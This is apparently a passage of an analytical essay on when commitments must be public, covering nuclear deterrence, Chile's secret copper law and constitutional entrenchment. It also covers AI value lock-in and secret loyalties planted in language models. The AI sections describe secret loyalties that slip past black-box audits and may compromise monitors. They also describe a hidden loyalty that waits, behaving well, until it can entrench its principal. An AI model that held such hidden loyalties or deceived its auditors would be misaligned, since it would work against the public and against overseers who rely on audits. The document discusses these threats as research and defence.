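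This protection depends on prime ministers being unable to prove what they wrote in their letters. If they could, those who had ordered retaliation would have reason to prove it, and enemies would infer that the others had not ordered it. Destroying the old letters helps for a similar reason. If historians found that eight of the last ten prime ministers had forbidden retaliation, enemies would think the next one more likely to forbid it too.

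Officials have kept few records that could leak. Pashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence holds no information about whether, as the press has claimed, the options in prime ministers' letters include retaliating, going to Australia, joining the American forces or leaving the decision to the captain. The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008) reports that Healey had to hide his unwillingness to retaliate during exercises to keep his job.

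### Israel's undeclared weapons

Israel has gone further than Britain, and for decades its governments have neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons. They have said only that Israel will not be the first to introduce such weapons into the Middle East. Scholars call this policy *opacity*. Few people doubt that Israel has them, especially since 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and a detailed account to the *Sunday Times*.

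Israel can stay silent about its nuclear weapons because its adversaries already believe it has them. An announcement would add little to their fear, but it would put neighbouring governments under more pressure to build their own weapons and make it harder for the United States to support Israel while opposing the spread of nuclear weapons elsewhere. These reasons for silence did not apply to the Soviet Union when it kept Perimeter secret.

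Israel has not published a trigger either, but its adversaries can reasonably guess that such a small country would be most likely to use nuclear weapons if it were about to be overrun. They have much less basis for guessing how it would respond to smaller attacks. In 1973, when foreign governments already suspected that Israel had the bomb, Egypt and Syria went to war with it to recover land it had occupied in 1967. Historians disagree about whether fear of nuclear weapons limited their aims, but a vague belief that Israel had them did not prevent a large conventional war.

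### Authority to launch without the president

American *predelegation*, which gave military commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, is a harder case. President Eisenhower first approved such instructions in the mid-1950s for the air defence of American territory. He approved broader ones in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The broader instructions let top commanders respond with nuclear weapons if nobody could reach the president during a Soviet missile attack on the United States or a sudden Soviet attack on major American forces in Europe.

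Plan R in *Dr. Strangelove* was therefore closer to the truth than most of its first audience could have known. Ellsberg warned the Kennedy White House about predelegation and was surprised when Kennedy kept it. He writes that Johnson, Nixon and Carter also kept it, and calls the policy "one of our highest national secrets", in a passage reproduced in the Green Party of the United States' *The Doomsday Machine Summary*. Blair wrote in 1993 that versions of the policy had lasted until at least the mid-1980s and were presumably still in force.

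Predelegation could have addressed the same fear of decapitation that led the Soviets to build Perimeter. Suppose a Soviet planner thought that the chance of retaliation after a surprise attack on Washington was only 5% if the president alone could order it, but 80% if commanders could act without him. With the payoffs from the attack example, the planner would recommend an attack in the first case but not in the second. Telling him about predelegation would have deterred him, but the Americans kept it secret, so he had to guess which case he faced.

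A slight suspicion of predelegation would have been enough to deter a Soviet officer. If he put the chance that it existed at *b*, his estimate of the chance of retaliation would be 0.05 + 0.75*b*, which is above the 9% threshold when *b* is more than about 5.5%. He might well have thought it at least that likely that the Americans had prepared for the loss of their president, and after 1961 he could have learned of the Looking Glass aircraft, whose crew could order a launch. But he would have had the same suspicions if no president had ever signed predelegation instructions, so the secret instructions themselves added nothing to deterrence except through leaks.

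Predelegation also had uses other than deterrence. The National Security Archive describes presidents who were willing to allow almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, and a weapon that destroys a bomber works whether or not the pilot expected it. Presidents also wanted to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances, and hoped that clear instructions would reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange. For these purposes, predelegation could stay secret because it didn't depend on what an adversary knew.

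Disclosing that a general could launch without the president would have made a Soviet planner surer of retaliation after an attack, but it might also have made him worry more about a launch even if the Soviets did not attack. In Myerson's terms, disclosure would have raised both probabilities, and deterrence depends on the difference between them.

The documents released since then are still incomplete. The US State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows one of the triggers, a nuclear attack on the United States confirmed by a set procedure. It also shows that the commander was to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. But the government has withheld the words that describe what he was to do once the attack was confirmed.

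### Existence and trigger

The American predelegation instructions were secret, but the Soviets certainly knew that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack. For deciding what a deterrer must reveal, it is therefore more useful to describe predelegation as a hidden mechanism than as a hidden commitment. The target has to believe that retaliation will follow the attack it has in mind, even if that is a strike on the capital, but it does not have to know whether a general, an aircraft crew or a sealed letter would bring the retaliation about.

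A deterrer must tell its target that the commitment exists and roughly what would trigger it. Outside observers should expect to learn little beyond this. They may learn more when a deterrer has to demonstrate a capability to make its threat believable, as with the submarine tracking of the 1980s, but even then they will usually see its effects without learning how it works.

The public may learn less about a deterrent than the target does. The Soviet navy learned about American submarine tracking from Walker's spying while the American public still knew nothing about it. A government can also inform only the target by delivering a threat through private channels, but this is harder if the threat depends on audience costs, which only a public threat creates.

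## How values can be locked in without anyone else knowing

Unlike a deterrer, someone who wants to fix an institution's values may be able to keep the whole plan secret. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's report for Forethought gives the most detailed argument that such an attempt could succeed and keep the values fixed for millions of years.

They assume that developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to store a detailed set of values without loss, to run an institution whose AI systems act on those values, and to protect that institution from anything that might stop it. These three steps differ in how much outsiders would have to know.

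### Storing the values

People who want later generations to share their aims have usually written them down, but writing leaves a lot out. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem created by new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that AGI would let people store whole minds instead, and officials could question these minds about each new case. A stored mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases at length with the people whose aims it preserves.

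Computers sometimes corrupt data, but the institution can correct errors by comparing several copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies about 0.001%. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep them in many places. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could then destroy them all.

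None of this depends on what outsiders believe. A copy in a locked vault lasts just as long if nobody knows about it. If someone wants to destroy it, secrecy makes it safer, as it does for a missile submarine.

### Getting AI systems to act on them

Rulers in the past could not keep a plan to lock in their values to themselves. A ruler who wanted a doctrine to survive him had to teach it to officials, soldiers and schoolchildren, any of whom might later change their minds. Many governments have fallen because the army or the security forces joined a coup or let it go ahead.

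AI systems could do these people's jobs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think designers could make such systems more single-minded than humans, who also want things like status and survival. Testers could put a system through many simulated crises, and might be able to read its reasoning directly. Replacing officials with AI systems would also mean that fewer people have to know what the institution is for. A few engineers would still have to know, but nobody outside the institution would.

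Locking in values this way works only if developers can give an AI system the goals they intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and it remains unsolved. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

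Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, and they think people could probably do this with enough time and money. The systems would not have to be smarter than humans. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to understand them, because it could ban faster competitors. Their values would not have to match the founder's exactly, because a founder might prefer one imperfect handover to a machine over a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations.

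### Whether the values would drift

The main objection is that a system that governs has to keep learning, and learning may change its values. Error correction prevents accidental changes to stored data, but not changes that come from the system working as designed. If an AI system kept its goal entirely separate from the rest of its thinking, learning new facts would not change the goal. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI system's values may be too.

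The concepts that define a goal can also stop fitting the world. Suppose the ruler who secretly trained his government's AI systems told them to keep his party in power. Forty years later the party splits, and each half claims the old name. Even if the systems fully understand the split, their goal may not determine which half to serve.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could keep an unused copy of the original system and start it up whenever such a question arose. This copy would have had no chance to drift, and the institution would only have to tell it what it needed to know to judge the case. Because the copy's answer might depend on how the institution summarised the facts, the institution could brief several copies in different ways and compare their verdicts. It could also reset its ordinary systems often, and have less experienced copies supervise those that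 had to learn a great deal.

A majority vote among copies would remove random drift, but not drift that pushes every copy in the same direction. The institution could respond by keeping its systems away from whatever information caused the change or, in the extreme case, by halting philosophy or even all technological progress. The authors think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to. But they are less sure of this step than of the other two, because they cannot identify and exclude every cause of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and is willing to stagnate.

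Some of these remedies are much easier to hide than others. Nobody outside a data centre would notice that its systems had been restored to an earlier version, but a ban on philosophy would be obvious. Secrecy protects the plan from opponents but makes drift harder to prevent. A ruler would find it hard to keep secret a large department that checks whether the systems are still loyal to him. His successors' engineers, who don't know about the loyalty, might remove it by accident while retraining the systems for some ordinary purpose.

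### Protecting the institution

Natural disasters are a fairly small threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Toby Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. An institution of machines would be hardier than humanity. Asteroids and volcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the sky with dust, and machines could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

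Human opponents are more dangerous. An institution that already had uncontested military and economic power would, to keep it, have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from escaping its control by settling space. If necessary, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost per person would be about $400 a year after thirty years.

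The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power would get this far. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he criticises William MacAskill for supposing that one power could keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios, a sudden takeover by a rapidly improving AI, might produce this, and he is sceptical of such scenarios. He adds that even a power that ruled the earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in about a billion years.

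Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that aliens could end a lock-in, though it would still last long enough to matter. Their argument doesn't need a sudden takeover, because they assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm the institution. This assumption makes their conclusion easier to defend, but governments can't agree to something they don't know about. Their report therefore shows at most that the world could lock in its values openly, not that one actor could do so in secret.

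A secretive actor could instead use power that others had built openly. In the ruler's country, everybody knows that AI systems run the police and military supply, and people are mistaken only about the systems' goal. Similarly, many governments might create a powerful AI institution to enforce a ban on biological weapons, and a few of its engineers might give it an additional aim. Outsiders would see the institution's surveillance but could not infer the hidden aim from it, because enforcing the ban alone might require just as much surveillance.

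Some routes to lock-in are impossible to hide. One is the widespread settlement of space, which Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists alongside AI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings.

How much of this will happen is also uncertain. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal they could never change, even if they changed their minds. In a 2025 essay, Forethought roughly estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

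### What secrecy is worth

The ability to keep an entrenching commitment secret is different from the benefit of doing so. A grandmother can easily keep the terms of her will secret, but she gains nothing by it if her family would never have objected to them. A dictator might gain enormously from secrecy but employ too many engineers to maintain it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much secrecy might be worth. Lasting control of an institution is worth 100 to an actor. Control has a 20% chance of lasting if the actor does nothing to entrench it, and a 90% chance if the actor entrenches it, which takes resources worth 5. If the actor discloses the plan, opponents have a 50% chance of stopping it. If they succeed, the actor still loses those resources, and control again has only a 20% chance of lasting.

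| Actor's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Do not entrench | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Entrench and disclose | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 − 5 | 50 |
| Entrench in secret | 0.9 × 100 − 5 | 85 |

Secrecy made a retaliatory device useless as a deterrent, but it is worth 35 to this actor. Entrenchment raises the values' chance of survival from 20% to 90% by limiting what later challengers can do, so it works whether or not they expect it.

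The gain from secrecy depends on how likely opponents are to stop the plan if they learn of it. If that chance is *d*, disclosing the plan is worth 85 − 70*d* and secrecy adds 70*d*. When *d* is only 5%, secrecy adds 3.5, which may not justify the effort of hiding the plan. Some rules also become stronger when everybody knows about them, a benefit of disclosure that this example leaves out.

The example also assumes that nobody discovers the secret plan. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, a state that is caught risks diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions, while an insider risks criminal prosecution. Suppose discovery is so damaging that the actor loses control and is left with only the cost of 5. If the chance of discovery is *c*, secrecy is worth 85 − 90*c*, which is better than disclosure if *c* is below about 39%. A government that faced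 nothing worse than sanctions could accept a higher chance of discovery.

### Secret loyalties

Secret loyalties in AI models are the clearest current case of a commitment that might work without outsiders knowing. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the 2026 position paper for ICML, uses the term only for loyalties that somebody created intentionally, and calls the actor the model serves the *principal*.

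*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as an instruction in a company's public document on how its model should behave. Regulators, customers and the press can object to a loyalty they can read about. The paper argues that secret loyalties escape this pressure, so defending against them requires technical work.

Companies have good reason not to advertise any favouritism their AI systems show toward them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems downplay their own creators' controversies. It also quotes public documents in which Anthropic says its model should not privilege the company's interests, and OpenAI says its assistant should not steer users toward an agenda of its own. A company that published the opposite policy would probably lose customers. This supports the claim that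 secrecy helps, though the favouritism may not be deliberate.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a loyalty by how wide a range of situations triggers it and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. The ruler in the example would need a loyalty that was broad in both respects, because he can't list everything that might threaten his party after his death. Researchers have so far built narrow loyalties, and the agenda treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce broader ones. It proposes building more test models and checking existing defences against them. It also calls for research on which attacks are practical, whether attackers could compromise the safety monitors, and how to find and remove a loyalty once it has been installed.

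The evidence that secrecy is possible comes mostly from audits of such test models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only question a model could hardly tell secretly loyal models from ordinary ones. Knowing whom the model served helped, but detection stayed low. Checks of the training data did better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models built with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, which the models do not disclose when auditors ask them directly.

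The Foundation for American Innovation describes an earlier experiment in which auditors found a goal planted in a model only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outside observers rarely have either. The foundation points out that a government with the access needed to check a model for hidden loyalties could also use that access to shape the model's behaviour. It therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator that does not answer to the president, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office.

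Hidden intentions may still leave traces in what a model writes. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) studied a model instructed to act helpful and honest while secretly wanting to harm people or to befriend them. It tested whether these intentions could be detected by a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. The score was the chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so guessing would earn 0.5. The base model scored 0.94 at distinguishing a secret wish to harm from no secret intention, and 0.88 at distinguishing it from a secret wish to befriend, while ordinary AI classifiers did little better than chance.

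This is encouraging for auditors, but the base model could not distinguish the two secret intentions when the answers were only sequences of numbers. The intentions also came from instructions, so the result may not carry over to a loyalty trained into a model. So far, the evidence shows that auditors with limited access can miss a narrow loyalty, so a clean result from them is only weak reassurance. It doesn't show that a loyalty broad enough to control a state could stay hidden from the developer's own staff for decades.

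### Planted goals and accidental ones

In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said that this was unintended and had emerged from information the model had about its origins. If so, nobody had made a commitment, but users still received answers that might favour Musk, as they would have if someone had planned it.

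A loyalty deliberately planted in an AI can do damage similar to that of a goal that arises by accident in training, but *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the planted loyalty is easier to defend against, because it has to serve somebody, while an accidental goal could be almost anything. The post counts about 25 especially worrying people a model might secretly serve, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more counting everybody with inside access. Auditors can test how a model treats each of them.

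A planted loyalty also has someone behind it. If investigators trace it to an employee, the company can dismiss that person and train a new model with more confidence, whereas the process that produced an accidental goal may produce another. The same person is unlikely to have reached every AI company, so models from different companies can check one another's work. This protection would weaken if one company moved far ahead of the rest, which is more likely than not, according to the post.

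Unlike a training process, a culprit can also be afraid of getting caught. According to the post, good detection and severe consequences will hopefully deter people from planting secret loyalties. Such a policy is a deterrent commitment, so a government or company using it has to publicise the penalties and convince insiders that it can detect tampering. It can still keep the details of its tests secret.

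The culprit may also fail to instil the intended loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attempt to make a model favour Kim Jong Un that instead makes it support authoritarian governments in general, which would expose the plot. According to the post, there is little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, because test models have mostly behaved as their makers intended. But those models had narrow loyalties and did not have to keep them through decades of learning and retraining.

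### Before and after completion

Secrecy matters most while other people can still stop the plan. At first, the ruler's ministers could simply refuse to install his systems. A year later, they would have to replace the systems while continuing to collect taxes, and once the systems also controlled the army, they might not be able to replace them at all. In the entrenchment example, *d* falls as the plan advances, and so does the gain from secrecy. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that a secretly loyal AI would do best to behave well until it had enough power to entrench its principal's position.

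Once opponents can no longer undo the lock-in, the actor may gain by announcing it. Suppose people who don't know how secure the regime is have a 30% chance of rebelling, and the actor would lose 10 by suppressing a rebellion. Convincing everyone that rebellion was hopeless would avoid an average loss of 3. But the actor would also lose 70*d* on average, because some opponents might use the information to find a weakness. The actor therefore gains by announcing once *d* is below about 4%.

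The announcement adds a deterrent commitment to the entrenching one. The AI systems would defeat a rebellion whether or not anyone knew about them, but they can deter one only if potential rebels believe the systems would win. The regime would also have to convince people that it wasn't bluffing, since a regime that hadn't finished its preparations could make the same announcement.

Some regimes would do better to stay silent even then. If citizens believe the errors in the voter rolls come from ordinary incompetence, they have little reason to rebel, and an announcement would give them one. Announcing makes more sense for a regime that people already resent and are thinking of overthrowing. A regime that is secure at home might also stay silent to avoid alarming foreign governments still strong enough to attack it.

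An actor may not know when it is safe to announce that it has locked in its values, because lock-in can be gradual. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could at first invest only enough to stay stable for a few decades, then extend this to several hundred years. It could also decide later exactly which values to keep. Leaders might make the early investments just to stay in power and avoid violent conflict while AGI is changing the world very quickly. There may then be no single moment when lock-in happens, and outsiders could miss it even if nobody is hiding anything. They might see only a long series of upgrades to government computers, each with an ordinary explanation.

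## When entrenchment needs publicity

The ruler who secretly trains his government's AI systems doesn't need anyone else to know his rule, because the systems carry it out. Most people who have tried to entrench something relied instead on judges, soldiers and clerks, who cannot enforce a rule they have never heard of. The third step of the argument, that an entrenching commitment achieves its purpose directly, is often false for commitments that depend on people to enforce them.

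### A contract with no court behind it

If a builder takes a customer's money and leaves the roof unfinished, a court can enforce the contract, but nobody stands above the state to enforce its constitution. The political theorist Russell Hardin therefore argued in *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014) that founding a constitution is a massive act of coordination, like a country settling on which side of the road to drive, rather than a contract. If the constitution is stable for a while, people form expectations around it, and anyone who goes against them ends up worse off even if nobody sets out to punish him. Most citizens follow the rules because this serves them better than trying to change them. The difficulty of getting everybody to move to new rules together keeps the existing ones in place.

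Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, asks why people in power would respect limits on what they may do. He treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Coordination is hard because citizens' situations differ and a government can favour some while it abuses others. The limits last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

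Suppose a president orders officials to cancel an election. Compared with obeying, an official who refuses gains 4 if enough of her colleagues also refuse, because the order then fails. She loses 6 if they don't, because the president dismisses her. If *p* is the chance that enough others will refuse, she refuses when

4*p* > 6(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 60%. If the constitution fixes the date of the election and everybody has read it, she can expect her colleagues to recognise the order as illegal and to expect the same of her. If she alone has found the date in a locked file, she knows that the order is illegal but has no reason to think that anyone will join her.

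Like a deterrent, a rule of this kind works through belief, but it depends on the beliefs of the people who enforce it. Its maker would be happy for his opponents not to know about it, but he can't tell a whole civil service without his opponents finding out.

### The German clause

Two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, can amend most of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). But under Article 79(3) they may not abolish the division of the country into states or the states' basic role in making laws, and they may not change the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters entrenched these provisions openly. The Parliamentary Council adopted the text on 8 May 1949, the parliaments of more than two-thirds of the states ratified it later that month, and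 the Basic Law requires its own publication in the Federal Law Gazette.

If the drafters had instead kept Article 79(3) secret, a government with the necessary majorities could have abolished the states without knowing it was breaking a rule. Giving copies only to the judges of the Constitutional Court would not have helped much. The judges could have annulled the amendment, but they have no police force to enforce their ruling, and ministers might reasonably have suspected them of inventing a clause that nobody else had seen.

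Article 20 now also gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This makes every citizen an enforcer of last resort, but citizens can defend the order only if they know about it.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that it will last. Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast, in a paper that PolicyEd summarises, cite research showing that most new constitutions fail and that the median democracy lasts sixteen years. A rule lasts only if enough people want it, or at least prefer it to the trouble of replacing it.

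### Changing one number

In the earlier example, an actor who entrenched his control in secret had a 90% chance of keeping it, because the mechanism didn't depend on anyone knowing the rule. Suppose he now relies on officials, who can't enforce the rule if they don't know about it. A few loyal colleagues may still protect his arrangements, so secret entrenchment gives him a 40% chance of keeping control. The other numbers stay the same.

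| Actor's choice | Machines enforce the rule | Officials enforce the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do not entrench | 20 | 20 |
| Entrench and disclose | 50 | 50 |
| Entrench in secret | 85 | 35 |

The secret plan is now worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35, so disclosure is better by 15, even though it gives opponents a 50% chance of stopping the plan. Secrecy would be better again if the secret rule had more than a 55% chance of surviving, or if opponents had more than about a 71% chance of stopping a disclosed one.

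An actor might also tell only the people who have to apply the rule. This works best if they are few and have no reason to tell anyone else.

### Pinochet's constitution

General Augusto Pinochet's military government, which ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, protected its interests with both open and hidden rules. It wrote its constitution in private but had to make the result public. As Barros (2009) recounts in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, appointed bodies prepared the materials, and the four military commanders settled the final text with their lawyers. The commanders presented it to the public in August 1980 and held a plebiscite on it during a state of emergency. The constitution took effect on 11 March 1981, kept Pinochet in office for eight more years and gave him wider powers of repression.

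It also protected the armed forces from later governments. According to a chronology from the University of Bern, nine senators were unelected, four of them former military or police commanders, and Pinochet received a seat for life. Vergara, in *The Battle for Chile's Constitution*, adds that elected presidents could not remove the commanders of the armed forces and police, and that a National Security Council of military men watched over the civilian government. Changing many important laws took four-sevenths of each chamber. *Constitution-Making and Democracy*, on the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, points out that reforming the constitution required agreement between the dictatorship's former opponents and its political heirs.

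These rules would have been useless if kept secret. If an elected president tried to dismiss the head of the army, the general could keep his post only if officers, judges and ministers all knew that the dismissal was void.

But opponents could also read the rules, and they found some they could use. The constitution provided for a plebiscite in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate should have another eight years. The junta chose Pinochet, and he lost. The head of the air force, General Fernando Matthei, acknowledged the result to reporters that night before the government did. Valenzuela, in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile*, describes how the opposition went from denouncing the constitution as illegitimate to accepting it as the way to change the regime. The constitution Pinochet had enacted led to a transition to democracy that he did not want.

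The protections for the military took longer to remove. Chile has amended the constitution dozens of times, and Díaz de Valdés (2026) considers the reforms of 1989 and 2005 the most important. The 1989 reform relaxed restrictions on political parties but also made the military more independent of civilian governments. Oxford Analytica's *CHILE* lists the president's right to dismiss commanders and the abolition of the unelected Senate seats among the later changes. The last unelected senators left in March 2006.

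Fuentes (2018), in *Shifting the Status Quo*, explains why right-wing parties accepted such reforms after strongly defending Pinochet's constitution. The political context had changed, and with it the priorities of the parties that could have blocked the reforms. For example, centre-left presidents had by then filled some of the appointed seats.

Replacing the whole constitution has proved harder. Voters rejected one proposed constitution in 2022 and another in 2023, though many of them disliked the old one. This is roughly what Hardin's theory predicts, since people who agree that a rule is bad may still fail to agree on a new one.

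### The Reserved Copper Law

Chile's armed forces also received a share of the country's copper income, under a law that hardly anyone could read. The arrangement was older than the dictatorship. *Ley Reservada del Cobre* (Álvarez Cárcamo, 2007) traces special laws for military funding back to the 1930s. In 1958, after Argentina shelled a Chilean lighthouse on an islet in the Beagle Channel and landed troops there, Chile's Congress imposed a 15% tax on copper mining profits to pay for the armed forces.

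Contreras (2010), in *Transparencia y Leyes Secretas en Chile*, dates the law's restricted publication to 19 November 1958 and describes how such publication worked. The official gazette mentioned in its summary that it had published a law, but the text went only to named people, on a separate sheet or two. Military staff supervised the printing and destroyed the spoiled copies and the metal plates.

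The military government rewrote the copper law between 1975 and 1987 in restricted editions, and the public could not read the result until the Diario Oficial published *Ley núm. 20.977* (2016). The copper law gave the armed forces 10% of the foreign sales of Codelco, the state copper company. If this came to less than $180 million in a year, a minimum that rose with American wholesale prices, the state made up the difference. So if Codelco had sold $1.2 billion of copper abroad, the forces would have received $120 million from the company and $60 million from the state. The Treasury split the money equally among secret accounts for the army, navy and air force, and left it out of the nation's general accounts.

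Quite a few people had to know about the law, because it gave duties to the Central Bank, the Treasury, the Comptroller General, the Chilean Copper Commission and the Superior Council of National Defence. The public did not have the text but knew that the law existed and roughly what it did. Ricardo Lagos, who became president in 2000, had promised in his programme to review it, and his successor, Michelle Bachelet, had promised to repeal it. By 2007 newspapers were printing the 10% figure.

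The secrecy ended after a citizen asked for the text. The Consejo para la Transparencia, which enforces Chile's freedom of information law, gives its own account of the case in *Desde la tradición del secretismo hacia una cultura de la transparencia* (2020). Officials refused the request on grounds of national security, and the citizen appealed to the council in November 2015. In March 2016 the council ordered them to release all of the text except the article that identified the accounts, partly because company reports, defence documents and bills in Congress had already revealed much of its content.

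Meanwhile, the press had reported corruption involving more than 5 billion pesos of copper money. Congress voted to end the secrecy in November 2016, and the gazette printed the law on 22 December, 58 years after its restricted publication. A law of September 2019 then replaced the law with a new way of funding the armed forces (Libertad y Desarrollo, *Minuta Presupuesto 2024 Ministerio de Defensa*, 2023).

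### What the Chilean comparison can bear

The main constitutional protections lasted about 15 years after Chile returned to democracy, and the copper law lasted about 29. This difference doesn't show that hidden entrenchment is more durable, because the copper law's opponents knew what to attack. Two presidents had campaigned on changing it. Álvarez Cárcamo defended the law because it kept military funding from swinging with political interests, and other politicians may have agreed. The unelected senators may also have helped to protect it. In 2004 the lower house voted to declassify the law as part of a wider bill, which then stalled in the Senate.

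Secrecy hid how the forces spent the money. This helped them while nobody looked closely, but it also made fraud easier, and the resulting scandal helped end the secrecy. The 2019 law that replaced this arrangement has had different problems. Libertad y Desarrollo quotes a clause for the 2024 budget that suspended some of the payments the law required.

The comparison suggests that the people who carry out a rule have to know it. The constitution required an elected president to accept generals he could not dismiss, and enforcing this took the cooperation of people throughout the state. The copper law required a handful of offices to move money every year, which their staff could do without the public seeing the text.

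Other Chilean laws fit the same pattern. In 2020 the transparency council counted 199 legal texts that were still secret, 138 of them from the military regime. Among those whose subject is known, about three-quarters concern the staffing of the armed forces. A few deal with state bodies and their powers, including the law that created the regime's secret police. That law could harm citizens who didn't know about it, because the police knew about it. The earliest secret law dates from 1900, and the council still did not know its subject.

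### Threats that protect a rule

Some commitments both entrench a rule and deter people from attacking it. Honduras's constitution barred presidents from re-election and forbade any amendment that would allow it. Anyone who proposed changing the ban would lose office at once and be unable to hold another for ten years. The ban and the penalty both needed publicity, because judges had to know the ban to apply it and the penalty could discourage only politicians who knew about it. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya after his opponents accused him of trying to get around the ban. The Supreme Court still set both aside in 2015, and the next president to seek re-election won.

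A regime with automated enforcement could announce the penalty while hiding the rule it protects. But the threat has to specify which act will be punished, and that may reveal what the regime cares about. If the ruler announced that anyone who retrained the tax ministry's AI systems would go to prison, engineers might wonder what was in them. He would do better to ban tampering with any government computer, since an honest government might do the same.

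A threat also makes disclosure less dangerous. Suppose a credible threat lowers opponents' chance of stopping a disclosed plan from 50% to 20%. Disclosure is then worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 − 5 = 71. The secret plan is worth about half that if officials enforce it, but 85 if machines do. So a ruler whose machines can enforce the rule without help would still rather hide it, at least until his opponents are too weak to remove it.

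### Declaring an AI system's loyalty

People might also declare openly whom an AI system serves. Imagine that four commanders, like those of Chile's junta, plan to hand their country's weapons to AI systems. None will agree if the systems might secretly obey one of the others. They could have the systems act only on orders that at least three of them have signed, and let each commander's engineers check that the systems do so. The rule would constrain the weapons even if nobody knew about it, but it would reassure the commanders only if they believed it was in force. They might also publish the rule to deter outsiders from attempting a coup.

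When a model's loyalty is declared publicly, people can also help enforce it. The public rules against favouritism that Anthropic and OpenAI have set for their models could make this possible. An engineer who found training data that pushed a model to favour the chief executive's interests could point to such a rule and expect colleagues to object, just as an official can point to the election date in the constitution. Without a published rule, she might assume that someone senior had approved the data and say nothing.

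But a company could declare one loyalty and train its model to have another. The declaration gives auditors something to test the model against, though they may still miss the hidden loyalty. Such declarations also tend to come from people whose aims others will accept. A minister who wanted the government's AI systems to serve him would have every reason to announce that they serve the constitution, just as an honest government would.

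### How many people a machine needs

Automation would make secrecy easier if it reduced the number of people who had to know a rule. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that nobody tells is about 90% with ten people, about 37% with a hundred, and less than 1% with five hundred. Replacing a few hundred officials with machines that ten engineers maintain would therefore make the secret much more likely to be kept, even if the engineers were no more discreet than the officials.

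The real evidence is mixed. For both the copper law and Perimeter, fewer people ran the system than could have revealed it. The copper law was a crude kind of automation because it used a fixed formula instead of a yearly decision about how much the forces should get. Clerks could apply the formula without the public or most of Congress having read it. But sums this large left traces in public documents, and outsiders worked out the formula long before they saw the text. Perimeter needed only a few officers in its bunker, but many more people had designed, built and tested it, and some of them eventually talked to Blair.

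AI may need fewer builders, since researchers made their secretly loyal test models without the resources of a state. But anyone who wants such a model to run a ministry also has to get it past the teams that choose, test and update the ministry's systems, either by deceiving them or by letting them in on the secret.

Machines also can't make people recognise a rule. Suppose German engineers secretly programmed the gazette's computers to reject any amendment that abolished the states. Parliament could still print the amendment on paper, and judges, officials and citizens would decide whether to treat it as valid. A secret program that controlled judges' salaries or the army's weapons would be harder to get around, because it could withhold something people needed whether or not they accepted its authority.

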